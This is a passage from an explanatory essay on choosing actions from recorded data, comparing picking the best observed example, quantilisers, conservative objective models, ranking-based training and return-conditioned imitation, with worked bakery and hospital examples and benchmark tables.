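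The chi-squared method has one advantage in this comparison, because the table uses its best β but keeps *n* fixed at 8,192. When the researchers also chose the best *n*, the two methods performed about equally well. They think this is because each answer was either right or wrong. A good policy can then choose evenly among the right answers, and the theory predicts that a well-chosen *n* is nearly optimal for such a policy. They expect a bigger difference on tasks such as judging whole proofs, but left those for later work.

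### Setting the limit without seeing the true objective

Someone has to choose how strong each method's limit is, and the best choice depends on facts about the true objective. A quantiliser requires the average hidden harm *k*, the chi-squared method requires *C* and ε, and the safety of a Kullback–Leibler penalty depends on the tail of the error. Huang and colleagues could choose the best β because they had the correct answers.

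*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting the limit from a generalisation bound, a proven maximum for a model's average error over ordinary cases. A company can get one by testing the model on examples kept out of training and adding a margin for chance. The essay then looks for the policy with the best expected value under the least favourable objective the bound allows. If the bound limits the average distance between the model's score and the true value, this policy is a quantiliser. Some other bounds give a policy that also leaves out the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy. As the model improves, the bound tightens and the company can safely optimise harder.

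A hypothetical case shows how much the margin matters. Suppose the scores of ordinary answers have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and the model overrates these answers by 0.01 on average and never by more than 10. Testing the model on 100,000 answers shows only that the average overestimate is below about 0.05, with a 5 per cent chance of error. The guaranteed true value is the pick's average score minus 1/*q* times the average overestimate.

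| Share of answers kept (*q*) | Average score | Guarantee if the company knew the true figure, 0.01 | Guarantee it can prove, using 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 1.93 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.67 | −2.33 |

The company would do best to choose from the top 3 per cent, but given its evidence it should choose from the top 10 per cent. With 1,000 test answers, the provable limit would be about 0.4, and no share it chose from would guarantee a value above zero. Bounds derived from theory alone can be even looser. The essay cites one that put an image classifier's error below 16 per cent, when the actual error was about 1.8 per cent.

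A commenter on the essay objected that almost any sensible way of restricting a policy, including a Kullback–Leibler penalty, is optimal against *some* set of possible objectives. A proof of optimality is therefore no help in choosing a method unless its worst case resembles the errors people actually face. Another commenter noted that people would be tempted to loosen the limit a little whenever this brings gains, since the harm may not show until it is too late. The essay's author agreed, but hoped that people would be less tempted to change a limit derived from theory than one picked by hand.

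A held-out test also compares the model with labels, so it can't reveal a gap between the labels and the true objective. To measure that gap, the company has to find out how some of its choices turn out. It could loosen the limit in stages, check the real results at each stage, and stop when they get worse. This works for common faults, but rare ones require far more checks than most people can carry out. If experts examine 300 ordinary answers and find nothing harmful, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary answers are harmful. Even then, a 1 per cent quantiliser could choose a harmful answer almost every time.

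## Breadth of the data

People call a record broad for three reasons: it contains many examples, its examples are spread over the action space, or some of its examples are good. A record can have any one of these properties without the others. A bakery's record of 10,000 white loaves with slightly different amounts of salt has many examples but little spread. A record of 100 recipes drawn at random from everything that flour, water, salt and yeast allow has widely spread examples, but perhaps none that anyone would buy. A record of only five recipes from a prize-winning cookbook has good examples, but they are few and cover little of the action space.

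Picking the best observed example mainly requires good examples in the data. Bad examples don't help because they are never picked, but a learned model can use them to learn where the objective's value drops. More examples help both methods, but only slowly if they resemble those already in the data.

### Narrow, patchy and full records

A narrow record harms both ways of choosing. Suppose the bakery's 100 recipes are so alike that their true values have a spread of only 0.3, while the noise in the marks is still 0.5. By the earlier formula, the recipe with the highest mark has a true value of 0.3 × 0.51 × 2.51, or about 0.39, compared with 2.24 when the spread was 1. Its mark is about 1.46 above average, so nearly three-quarters of its apparent advantage is luck.

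More records of the same kind don't help much. With 10,000 records, the pick would be worth about 0.59. Even someone who knew the true value of all 10,000 could get only 1.16, because none of the recipes is very good.

To do better, the bakery has to leave the narrow region, and its model is then extrapolating. Suppose value rises in a straight line with the amount of some ingredient, and the bakery fits a line to its 100 marks. If the recorded amounts have a spread of *w*, the typical error of the line at a distance *d* from the average amount is

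$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{100}}\sqrt{1+\frac{d^2}{w^2}}$$

At a distance of 3, the error is 0.16 if the recorded amounts have a spread of 1, and 0.50 if they have a spread of 0.3. The bakery would need about 1,000 narrow records to predict as well as it could with 100 broad ones. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the relationship is a straight line. The bakery couldn't confirm this from narrow records, since almost any curve looks straight over a narrow range.

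A record that contains something good but leaves large regions empty favours picking the best observed example over an unrestricted search. The bakery had such a record. It searched recipes unlike any it had recorded and ended up with one worth about 1.2, well below its best recorded recipe.

When the record covers the whole space, the model's errors are small everywhere and searching widely becomes an advantage. With an error of 1 on all 10,000 recipes, optimising the model found a recipe worth 2.72. If the bakery has baked every recipe worth distinguishing several times, both methods pick the same recipe, because the one with the highest average mark also has the highest prediction from the model. The model therefore helps most when the data cover the space well but lack the best actions.

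### The best design in the data as a yardstick

People who design molecules, materials and robots often have to work from existing measurements, because testing a new design is expensive. When they compare methods for doing this, they usually report the score of the best design in the data next to the results. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) contains eight design tasks of this kind, which many later papers use.

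- TF Bind 8 and TF Bind 10 ask for a DNA sequence of 8 or 10 letters that binds strongly to a certain protein. Measurements exist for every possible sequence. The data contain half of the 8-letter sequences and 50,000 of the million or so 10-letter ones.
- Ant and D'Kitty ask for the body shape of a simulated four-legged robot.
- Superconductor asks for a material that superconducts at a high temperature.
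- ChEMBL asks for a molecule with high activity in a laboratory test.
- NAS asks for the layout of a neural network that classifies small photographs. Its data are randomly chosen layouts.
- Hopper asks for the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a one-legged robot. The data are weights saved while a learning program practised.

The benchmark usually leaves out the best designs. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe its common protocol as training on the worst-performing of the collected designs. The TF Bind 8 scores fit this description, since the best sequence in the data scores 0.439 on a scale where the best possible sequence scores 1. A random half of all sequences would have an even chance of containing the best one, and less than one chance in a thousand of missing all of the top ten.

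The simplest way to optimise a learned model here is gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a design slightly in the direction that most increases its predicted score. Trabucco and colleagues ran it for 200 steps, starting from the 128 best designs in the data. The last column of the table is for conservative objective models, a more cautious method explained below.

| Task | Designs in the data | Best in the data | Gradient ascent | Conservative model |
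|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 32,898 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| TF Bind 10 | 50,000 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 |
| Superconductor | 21,263 | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| Ant | 25,009 | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty | 25,009 | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| NAS | 1,771 | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| ChEMBL | 1,093 | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 |
| Hopper | 3,200 | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 |

The comparison favours the model in two ways. First, withholding the top designs lowers the score of the best observed example. Second, each method proposes 128 designs and is scored by the true objective on only the best one, while someone who repeats the best recorded design gets a single attempt. So the table shows whether a model can find something better when 128 designs can be tested, but not whether the one design it ranks highest would be better.

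Even with these advantages, plain gradient ascent ended below the best recorded design on four of the eight tasks. On Ant, the search started from designs that included the one scoring 0.565. After 200 steps, the predicted scores had risen but the real scores had fallen, and the best of the 128 designs scored 0.293.

The number of examples doesn't explain where picking the best one failed. Ant has about as many as TF Bind 8, but its 25,009 points are very few for a space of 60 continuous measurements, whereas the TF Bind 8 data contain half of all possible designs. All ten methods that Trabucco and colleagues tested beat the best recorded design on TF Bind 8, and the worst of them scored 0.798. All ten also beat it on TF Bind 10, but by much less, even though that dataset has more examples. On the sparser tasks, repeating the best recorded design was hard to beat, doing better than seven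 of the ten methods on ChEMBL and six on Hopper.

A learned model can also be wrong about designs close to a recorded one. On D'Kitty, slightly turning only the base of one front leg can greatly reduce the score, and a model fitted to scattered examples easily misses such a drop.

Spreading the data more evenly wouldn't necessarily help. Trabucco and colleagues drew 3,200 designs at random for some of the tasks, and these generally scored below the best in the data. Good designs make up a small part of the space, so most of a random sample describes bad ones.

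A model can sometimes work without full coverage. If a design's value is the sum of separate contributions from its parts, the data only has to include a good choice for each part, as with the courier's two half-good routes.

The results for Superconductor and ChEMBL need more caution than the rest. Nobody made the proposed materials and molecules, so another learned model supplies their "true" scores. Trabucco and colleagues trained it on more data than the methods were given, and for superconductors its ranking of unseen materials had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured ranking. They acknowledge that it may not always be accurate. If the model a method optimises scores a design too highly, this second model could make the same mistake.

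### Training a model to be conservative

Conservative objective models beat the best recorded design on all eight tasks, although on NAS the margin was far smaller than the variation between runs. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, whose main idea is to find the designs that a search would choose and lower their predicted scores during training.

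1. Take designs from the data and improve each one by 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model. The results are the designs that the model is most likely to overrate.
2. Adjust the model to fit the recorded labels, and at the same time push its predictions down on the designs from step 1 and up on the recorded designs.
3. Repeat these two steps until training ends. Then start from the best design in the data, take 50 steps, and return the result.

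Write μ for the distribution of designs that step 1 produces. The model minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[(\hat f(a)-y(a))^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}\big[\hat f(a)\big]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\hat f(a)\big]\Big)$$

The number α sets the strength of the caution. To see what the second term does, hold μ fixed and imagine a model that can set the prediction for each action separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

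$$\hat f(a)=y(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)}-1\right)$$

With α = 0.1, the model lowers its prediction by 0.9 for any design that the search reaches ten times as often as it occurs in the data, and raises it by 0.1 for a recorded design that the search never reaches. The penalty therefore depends on how far the search has moved from the data and doesn't require an estimate of the model's uncertainty. A real network can't set each prediction separately. Lowering one prediction also lowers those for similar designs, and training on nearby recorded designs raises them again.

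If α is too small, the model still overestimates scores, and if it is too large, the search can't leave the data. Trabucco and colleagues let the training procedure adjust α so that the average prediction for designs from the search exceeds the average for recorded designs by no more than a fixed limit. After putting all scores on a common scale, they used one limit for all tasks with continuous measurements and another for all tasks with discrete choices, so setting the limit doesn't require the true objective.

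They also prove that, with α large enough, the average predicted score of the designs the search finds is no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes that the true objective is smooth and uses an idealised description of how networks learn. Because the result concerns an average over many starting points, the predicted score of the one design finally recommended may still be too high.

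In practice, the conservative model's largest benefit was stability. Trabucco and colleagues kept taking gradient steps and measured the true score along the way. The score stayed high with the conservative model but was much more sensitive to the number of steps with an ordinary model. Stability matters because someone who can't observe the true objective doesn't know when to stop. However, the model's caution can also lower the score. On Superconductor, where plain gradient ascent worked, the conservative model scored only 0.439, compared with 0.518 for gradient ascent.

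The search starts at the best example in the data and stops after a fixed number of steps, so this method is an attempt to improve on picking that example. It needs data with a reasonable starting point and enough examples around it.

### Why low average error isn't enough

Ma and Zhao proved that a model can explain nearly all the variation in the labels and still rank the worst action first. More data is not always a remedy. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review results showing that on some problems no reasonable amount is enough.

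One of these problems is choosing sites for ten shops so that they reach as many customers as possible. If we can find out how many customers any set of sites would reach, we can choose fairly easily by repeatedly adding the site that brings in the most new customers until we have ten. This always reaches at least 63 per cent of the maximum. We can also learn from a moderate number of recorded sets and their customer totals to estimate the total for nearly all other sets drawn in the same way.

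But we can't in general combine the two. For some problems of this kind, no method can guarantee more than a tiny fraction of the maximum from a record of reasonable size, and that fraction shrinks towards zero as the number of possible sites grows. This is true however the recorded sets are chosen, so spreading them differently doesn't help. A similar result holds for some smooth-sided valleys whose lowest point would be easy to find with new measurements. Qian and colleagues explain that the best answer in these problems depends on a hidden grouping of the options. The records contain almost no information about the part of the grouping that matters, and most totals can be predicted well without it.

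These results apply to every method, including picking the best observed example, so they give no reason to prefer it. Earlier work that Qian and colleagues cite found that, under certain assumptions about the sample, a share of the maximum can be guaranteed if the data record *which* customers each set of sites reached, and not just how many. More informative labels can therefore provide a guarantee that more examples can't. In other work they cite, the aim is only to choose well from a sample of actions instead of the whole space, and low average error is what that requires. A company can therefore put some trust in an ordinary accuracy test if it uses its model to choose among options of the usual kind, but not if it lets the model search every possible option.

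Qian and colleagues add a condition of their own. The model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, only on the actions that the search looks at. In the shop problem, they prove a guarantee for adding one site at a time when every prediction consulted along the way is within a given percentage of the truth. For ten shops, their formula gives these figures:

| Largest error in any prediction consulted | Guaranteed share of the maximum |
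|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 1% | 59% |
| 10% | 30% |

The guarantee weakens quickly because an error at one step carries over into the next. The condition is also hard to check. The search path depends on the model, so nobody knows beforehand which predictions need to be right, and checking them requires true values for actions that may not be in the data. The condition is still useful for deciding where to concentrate training, and conservative objective models already do this by correcting the predictions that a search would reach.

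Qian and colleagues apply the idea by building paths of steadily improving designs from the recorded ones, then training a generative model to produce such paths. Across five of the *Design-Bench* tasks, their method had the best average rank of 25 methods, at 3.1. An average rank doesn't show by how much any method beat the best recorded design.

### Training on order instead of scores

To choose well, a model only has to rank good actions above bad ones. Suppose three recipes have true values of 9, 8 and 2. One model predicts 8.4, 8.6 and 2.0, so it picks the second-best recipe even though its mean squared error is only 0.24. Another predicts 5, 4 and 3, which gives a mean squared error of 11, but it picks the best recipe.

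*Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2025) found that a measure of ranking quality had a significantly stronger correlation than prediction error with the quality of the designs a search eventually found. Lyu and colleagues develop the theory. They define the ranking error as the probability that the model puts a clearly worse design above a near-optimal one. If the true scores of the two kinds differ by at least γ, then

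$$\text{ranking error}\;\le\;\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\Big(\text{MSE on near-optimal designs}+\text{MSE on the rest}\Big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The two kinds of design count equally in this limit, however rare the good ones are in the data. Suppose γ is 0.2, near-optimal designs make up 1 per cent of the data, and the model has a mean squared error of 0.05 on them and none elsewhere. The overall error is only 0.0005, which looks excellent. But the limit on the ranking error is 5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If the error were 0.0005 on both kinds, the limit would be 0.1.

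Their method trains on pairs of designs. It divides the data into a high-scoring part and the rest, and nine pairs in ten take one design from each. If *h* is the model, the penalty for a pair in which *a* is better than *b* is

$$\max\big(0,\;0.4-[h(a)-h(b)]\big)$$

The loss is zero once the model scores the better design at least 0.4 higher than the worse one. The model doesn't have to learn exactly how bad a bad design is, so more of its capacity goes into distinguishing good designs from the others. Its scores are not forecasts, however, so a bakery could use such a model to choose a recipe but not to predict how well the recipe will do.

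Lyu and colleagues prove that ranking is better only when near-optimal designs are hard to separate from the rest by score, the model ranks the training pairs well, and the data isn't too unlike the good designs. The proof compares upper limits on the two kinds of error, and these limits may differ from the errors themselves.

As an illustration, they used the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs and three equally high peaks, and trained only on the worst 60 per cent of the collected designs. A network trained to minimise squared error learned a flattened version of the function and missed one peak, while the ranking method recovered all three. The ranking errors of all the methods grew as the test included designs further from the data. Their theoretical guarantee also weakens as the distance between the good designs and the data increases. Ranking makes better use of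 the available data, but it can't supply information about regions without data.

On five *Design-Bench* tasks, the new method had the best average rank, 1.6 among seven recent methods. It scored 0.941 on Ant, 0.959 on D'Kitty, 0.506 on Superconductor, 0.988 on TF Bind 8 and 0.686 on TF Bind 10. These scores are well above those of the best recorded designs but close to some in the table above. The conservative model had already reached 0.944 on Ant and 0.730 on TF Bind 10, and plain gradient ascent had reached 0.518 on Superconductor. The improvement is in consistency, since the ranking method does well on all five tasks. Lyu and colleagues left out ChEMBL, NAS and Hopper, which have the fewest examples, so we can learn little from their results about small records.

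### When random data were better than good data

If a model needs varied data more than good data, it might learn more from careless work than from expert work. Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) found this in factory scheduling, in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*. Each job consists of operations in a fixed order, several machines may be able to perform an operation, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible.

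The researchers collected schedules for 500 made-up problems from three sources. Dispatching rules, which are simple rules of thumb such as doing the shortest operation next, gave 16 schedules per problem. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its best schedules, gave 200, and a program that made every choice at random gave 100. The researchers then trained policies on each set of schedules. One policy imitated the recorded choices, and another used a learned model of value with a penalty on unrecorded choices, much like the penalty in conservative objective models.

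The table shows the percentage by which the resulting schedules for new problems were longer than the best known or best computed ones. Each policy produced one schedule per problem. The second column shows the number of distinct pairs of situation and choice in the data, relative to the number for the dispatching rules, which is set to 1.

| Source of the data | Distinct pairs | Best schedules from the source itself | Imitation | Value model |
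|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 1.0 | 14.1 | 29.1 | 12.3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.0 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 13.1 |
| Both of these | 4.0 | 6.7 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Random choices | 7.7 | 28.2 | 21.9 | 10.7 |

Imitation did best with the good schedules, and the value model did best with the random ones. Adding the dispatching rules' schedules to the genetic algorithm's made imitation much worse and the value model slightly better. The genetic algorithm supplied twice as many schedules as the random program, so the number of schedules can't explain the value model's preference, but its schedules were so similar that they contained fewer than half as many distinct choices. Across these datasets and some mixtures, results were closely related to the number of distinct pairs (the rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.95) and not significantly related to the schedules' average quality.

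Van Remmerden and colleagues suggest that bad schedules help because they let the model distinguish choices that turned out badly from choices that nobody had tried. Without such examples, a cautious method has to treat both as risky. In line with this, a value-based method that never uses predictions for unrecorded choices gained nothing from the random data.

The differences for the value model are modest, however. The genetic algorithm's figure of 13.1 varied by about 2 points between training runs, and in a smaller version of the experiment the random data were ahead by only 0.3 points. It is safer to conclude that breadth made up for very poor quality than that random data are better. The learned policy's first attempt also didn't beat the genetic algorithm's best schedules, but the shortest of 100 schedules it drew did, bringing the excess down to 5.9 per cent. Anyone can calculate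 exactly how long a proposed schedule takes, so choosing the shortest involves no model error.

van Remmerden and colleagues identified two features of scheduling that make random data useful. Every choice gets an immediate score, the delay it adds, and these scores sum exactly to the true objective. And every schedule has the same number of steps, so even a terrible one shows what happens late in the process. They then removed these features in turn.

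- When each recorded schedule had a 10 per cent chance of breaking off at every step, the value model trained on random data gave an excess of 39 per cent, the worst of the four. The dispatching rules were best, with 27 per cent.
- When every delay counted as 1 whatever its length, random data were again the worst, at 20.5 per cent, and the genetic algorithm's data were best, at 17.6.
- When the only score came at the end, the excess was 13.7 per cent with random data and 12.9 with the genetic algorithm's.

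Some of these gaps are also small compared with the variation between runs, but the advantage of random data disappeared in all three tests. The second result shows the effect of the label gap. A model can work out good choices from bad examples only if the scores measure how bad those examples are. When the score is crude, examples from a capable source contain information that the score leaves out.

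Many real records lack both features. A robot that moves at random falls over in the first second, so its record contains nothing about walking. A hospital can't see how much each decision contributed to a patient's recovery. Collecting a record of random treatments would also be unethical.

### High coverage or high quality

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, asked whether robots learning from recorded attempts benefit more from better actions or from a wider range of situations. They recorded expert programs guiding a simulated four-legged robot through a maze and turning a pen with a simulated robot hand, with different amounts of random noise added to the movements. More noise made the recorded actions worse but took the robots into more situations. Policies trained on the noisier data generally did better.

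A further experiment suggests why. The researchers let trained policies go on practising in six tasks and compared their actions with those of an expert. In many of the tasks, the policies got closer to the expert only in situations they had got into themselves, not in situations like those in the original data. The gap between their actions and the expert's in the situations they got into also best predicted their performance. The original data had already taught the policies about as much as they could learn about familiar situations, and most of the remaining room for improvement was in unfamiliar ones.

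The benefit of broad data depended on how the policy used the learned values. One common method, a softer version of filtered imitation, copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high predicted value. Another adjusts the actions to raise their predicted value, with a penalty for moving away from the recorded ones. On a walking task with varied and mostly poor data, the first method scored 99 and the second 191, using the same learned values. The second was as good or better in 15 of 16 comparisons. A policy that copies can only reproduce or average the recorded actions, so it leaves unused much of what the model learns from broad data.

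Park and colleagues advise people who collect data to prioritise coverage over quality, particularly in situations the best policy is likely to reach. The focus on those situations matters because their noisy data came from experts, so the data were both broad and centred on good behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that data from someone who never gets near the goal would work as well. Park and colleagues also note that, in practice, imitation with more expert data has often beaten methods that learn values, even when those methods had plenty of data. If a company can buy more expert examples cheaply, imitation may still be the better choice.

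### Testing the model on designs better than its training data

A test can show whether the data are broad enough in a particular case. The bakery can extend the earlier calibration test, in which it hid its 20 best recipes from the model, much as Lyu and colleagues hid the best designs for the Branin function. The extended test would check whether the model ranks the hidden recipes above the rest, even if its predicted marks are wrong.

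To find out, the bakery should hide 20 ordinary recipes too, so that the test also includes unfamiliar bread that isn't especially good. It can then pair every hidden top recipe with every hidden ordinary one and count how often the model ranks the ordinary one higher. An error rate near 50 per cent is no better than chance, and the bakery should then stay with its best observed recipe. If the model gets nearly all the pairs right, it can recognise recipes that are better than those it learned from.

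Selection error affects this test as well. The bakery chose the 20 best recipes by their marks, so those marks are too high, by about 0.3 on average with a spread of 1 in true value and noise of 0.5. A perfect model would therefore seem to underrate the hidden recipes. If any of the bread is left, the bakery can have a second panel taste it and use the new marks for the comparison.

The bakery can also vary how many of its top recipes it hides from the model. If the model still ranks recipes correctly with the top 40 missing, it is reasonable to search a little beyond the complete record. If the model works with the top 10 missing but fails with the top 20 missing, the bakery should allow only a small step beyond the record.

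A model that passes has still been tested only on recipes that a baker once thought worth trying. A search can arrive at a recipe that no baker would have considered, much as gradient ascent did with robot bodies on Ant. The most direct check is to try the model's top choice once. With noise of 0.5, a single tasting would have shown that the bakery's model had badly overrated the unfamiliar recipe.

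## How much the best behaviour varies

The bakery needs one recipe for all its shops, and a good recipe makes good bread nearly every time. In a hospital, the right treatment differs from patient to patient, and a treatment that cures one patient may fail on another who seems just the same. Illnesses also differ in how many treatments work, from only one to many. Which way of choosing is better depends on the kind of variation.

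### When each situation needs its own action

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 combinations of drugs and doses. As in the bakery example, the true values have a spread of 1 and the labels contain noise of 0.5. If all patients are alike, the hospital can compare all 1,000 records, and by the earlier formula, picking the best one gains about 2.90 over an average treatment. If patients fall into 100 groups whose needs have nothing in common, each group has only ten records, and picking the best of ten gains about 1.38. If every record comes from a patient with unique needs, there is nothing to choose from, and the gain is zero.

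The last column of the table shows how large a learned model's error could be before searching 10,000 combinations using the model did worse than picking the best record for each situation.

| Situations | Examples in each | True value of the pick | Break-even error of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.24 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.38 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.50 | 7.6 |
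| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | No limit |

Dividing the 1,000 records into groups of ten makes the best observed example in each group much easier to beat. But the model learns from the same 1,000 records, and its error also grows when it has to learn the needs of more groups. It gains an advantage only if results in one group are evidence about another, because otherwise it too has only ten relevant records per group.

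Suppose a treatment's values in any two groups have a correlation of *r*. A treatment picked for its value in one group then has, on average, *r* times that value in another. The hospital could ignore the groups and give everyone the best of the 1,000 treatments, for an expected value of 2.90 × *r*. This beats picking within each group when *r* is above about 0.47. A simple model does better than either method. It multiplies labels from other groups by *r*, leaves labels from the patient's own group unchanged, and picks the treatment with the highest result. At *r* = 0.47, the model gives about 1.6, compared with about 1.4 for each of the other two methods.

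Doctors borrow more selectively, by thinking back to similar patients. If a group's correlation with the ten groups most like it is 0.8, the best of those groups' 100 records is worth 0.8 × 2.24, or about 1.79, to the group, compared with 1.38 from its own ten records.

Relying on similar cases works well when patients differ in only a few respects. In a simple example, a hospital has 1,000 patients on record and wants to find the ten most like a new one. Each relevant feature, such as age or weight, is spread evenly over its range and independent of the others.

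| Features that matter | Share of each feature's range needed to find ten patients | Records needed to find ten within a tenth of each range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 3 | 22% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 63% | 100 billion |

With ten features, the "similar" patients can differ by 40 years in age and by the same fraction of the range in every other feature. Their best treatment is then hardly better evidence than anyone else's.

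A fitted model can do better than a search for the most similar patients if the real relationship is simple. If only two of the ten features affect which drug works, a model can learn to ignore the other eight, whereas the search gives all ten equal weight. If each feature adds a separate effect, the model needs to estimate only about one number per feature for each drug. If the best treatment depends on all ten features in an arbitrary way, 1,000 records aren't enough for any method.

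### When the best result was luck

Suppose one action is a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and loses 5 otherwise, for an average of −3.5. Another action always pays 3. Once anybody has won the gamble, the highest payment in the data will be 10, and someone who repeats the best observed example will gamble.

| Recorded gambles | Chance that the highest single result favours gambling | Chance that the highest average does |
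|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 99.5% | Practically 0% |

Better measurement would reduce the noise in a tasting panel's marks, but it doesn't help here, because the winner really did receive 10. In the bakery example, every label was equally noisy, so more records always improved the expected value of the pick. Here a longer record makes the choice worse. The gamble's results vary and the safe action's don't, so picking the highest result favours the gamble because it is erratic.

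If people have repeated each action in the same situation, they can easily find the best one by averaging each action's results. A hospital whose patients are all different needs some kind of model to decide which patients count as similar before it can average their results.

Filtered imitation is vulnerable too. If half of a large record consists of gambles and half of the safe action, the gambles that won make up the top 5 per cent. The results of copying the best-scoring part of the record are as follows:

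| Share of the record kept | Gambles among the records kept | Average result of copying them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | −0.25 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.35 |
| 25% | 20% | 1.70 |
| 10% | 50% | −0.25 |
| 5% | 100% | −3.50 |

A loose filter removes most of the losing gambles and does much better than copying everything. A strict filter keeps mainly the winning gambles, and copying the top 5 per cent gives the worst result in the table. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) finds the same pattern with 100 options, one of which reliably scores about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the score that counts as a success improves the copied policy at first, but past a certain point the policy favours options that score poorly on average and occasionally very well.

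### Asking a policy for a high score

Another way to copy successes is return-conditioned imitation. Engineers train a policy to predict which action people took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. They then ask it for an action that goes with a high reward. The Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of neural network as a language model, is the best-known example. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a policy asked for a total of *G* in situation *s* chooses action *a* with probability

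$$\pi(a\mid s,G)=\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)\times\frac{\Pr(G\mid s,a)}{\Pr(G\mid s)}$$

The fraction measures how much more often than usual the action led to exactly *G*. It doesn't depend on the action's other outcomes. In the example above, the policy always gambles when asked for 10.

Asking for 3 would fix the problem here, but *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a case where asking for the right amount isn't enough. One action always gives a reward of 1. A second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and a third is another gamble that loses on average. The data contain each action equally often. Of the attempts that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the second, so a policy asked for 1 copies that mixture and averages −0.17. More data from the same source wouldn't change these proportions.

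Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind reliably delivers what someone asks for only if the request carries no information about the world's luck. Being told that an attempt earned 10 reveals that the gamble won. Being told that it was of a kind that *averages* −3.5 reveals nothing about how it turned out. Their remedy, called ESPER, relabels the data accordingly:

1. One network sorts the recorded attempts into clusters. A second network tries to predict what the world will do next, and the training penalises the first network if knowing an attempt's cluster helps the second. Clusters can therefore reflect what the player did, but not whether the player was lucky.
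2. Another network learns the average reward in each cluster.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this average, in place of the reward that the attempt happened to earn.

They tested it on the gamble and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time, and some of the data came from a player who always played there. Many of the recorded wins were therefore presumably luck. The other game was a simplified version of 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The comparison included conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns a value for each action and lowers the values of actions that the data don't support. The best possible average is 1 on every task.

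| Task | Return-conditioned imitation | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for return-conditioned imitation is doubtful, because Paster and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the method never averaged more than 0.2 on the game. Both figures are well below ESPER's. On 2048, increasing the data from 5 per cent of the full set to all 5 million steps didn't improve return-conditioned imitation, while ESPER came closer to its target scores.

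ESPER replaces each result with an average over similar attempts, as a learned model of value does, so it has some of the same weaknesses. It fails if the network can't predict the world reasonably well, its two competing networks can be hard to train, and different runs can produce different clusters. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) proposes a similar remedy, which limits the policy to what its own actions can control. This method also beat return-conditioned imitation in highly random environments, but it can't combine the good parts of different attempts.

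### How much luck is too much

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out how close to predictable the world has to be. Suppose an attempt has *H* steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and at every step the chance of anything but the usual outcome is at most δ. Let α be the share of recorded attempts that earned the requested total. If someone makes the right request, and the policy keeps subtracting what it has already earned, return-conditioned imitation falls short of the best policy by at most

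$$\delta\left(\frac1\alpha+3\right)H^2$$

With δ = 0.001, α = 0.1 and ten steps, the limit is 1.3 out of a possible 10. With 100 steps it is 130, which is more than the possible 100, so it guarantees nothing. The limit includes the term 1/α because the rarer the result asked for, the more likely it is to be due to luck.

Large losses occur even in worlds that are almost predictable. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise nothing. A policy asked for 1 always takes the second action and averages 0.98 less than the safe action would give. Asking for 0.99 would fix this, but no requested reward fixes their next example. There, a good action gives 1 with a probability of 99 per cent and a bad one with a probability of 1 per cent, but the bad action makes up 99 per cent of the choices in the data. Successes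 with the bad action are therefore as common in the data as successes with the good one, so a policy asked for 1 chooses each half the time. It averages 0.50, while the good action would average 0.99.

Copying still helped in that example, because the original behaviour earned only about 0.02. How much luck matters depends on both how rare the good action is in the data and how random the world is.

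Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove an almost identical guarantee for imitating the top-scoring share of attempts, with α replaced by the chance of ending up above the cut-off from each situation. The main difference is that filtering discards the low-scoring attempts, while return-conditioned imitation can still learn from them how the world works. Requesting a higher reward than any in the data doesn't overcome this limit. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the reward a policy earns rises with the reward requested until the request nears the best in the data, then drops sharply.

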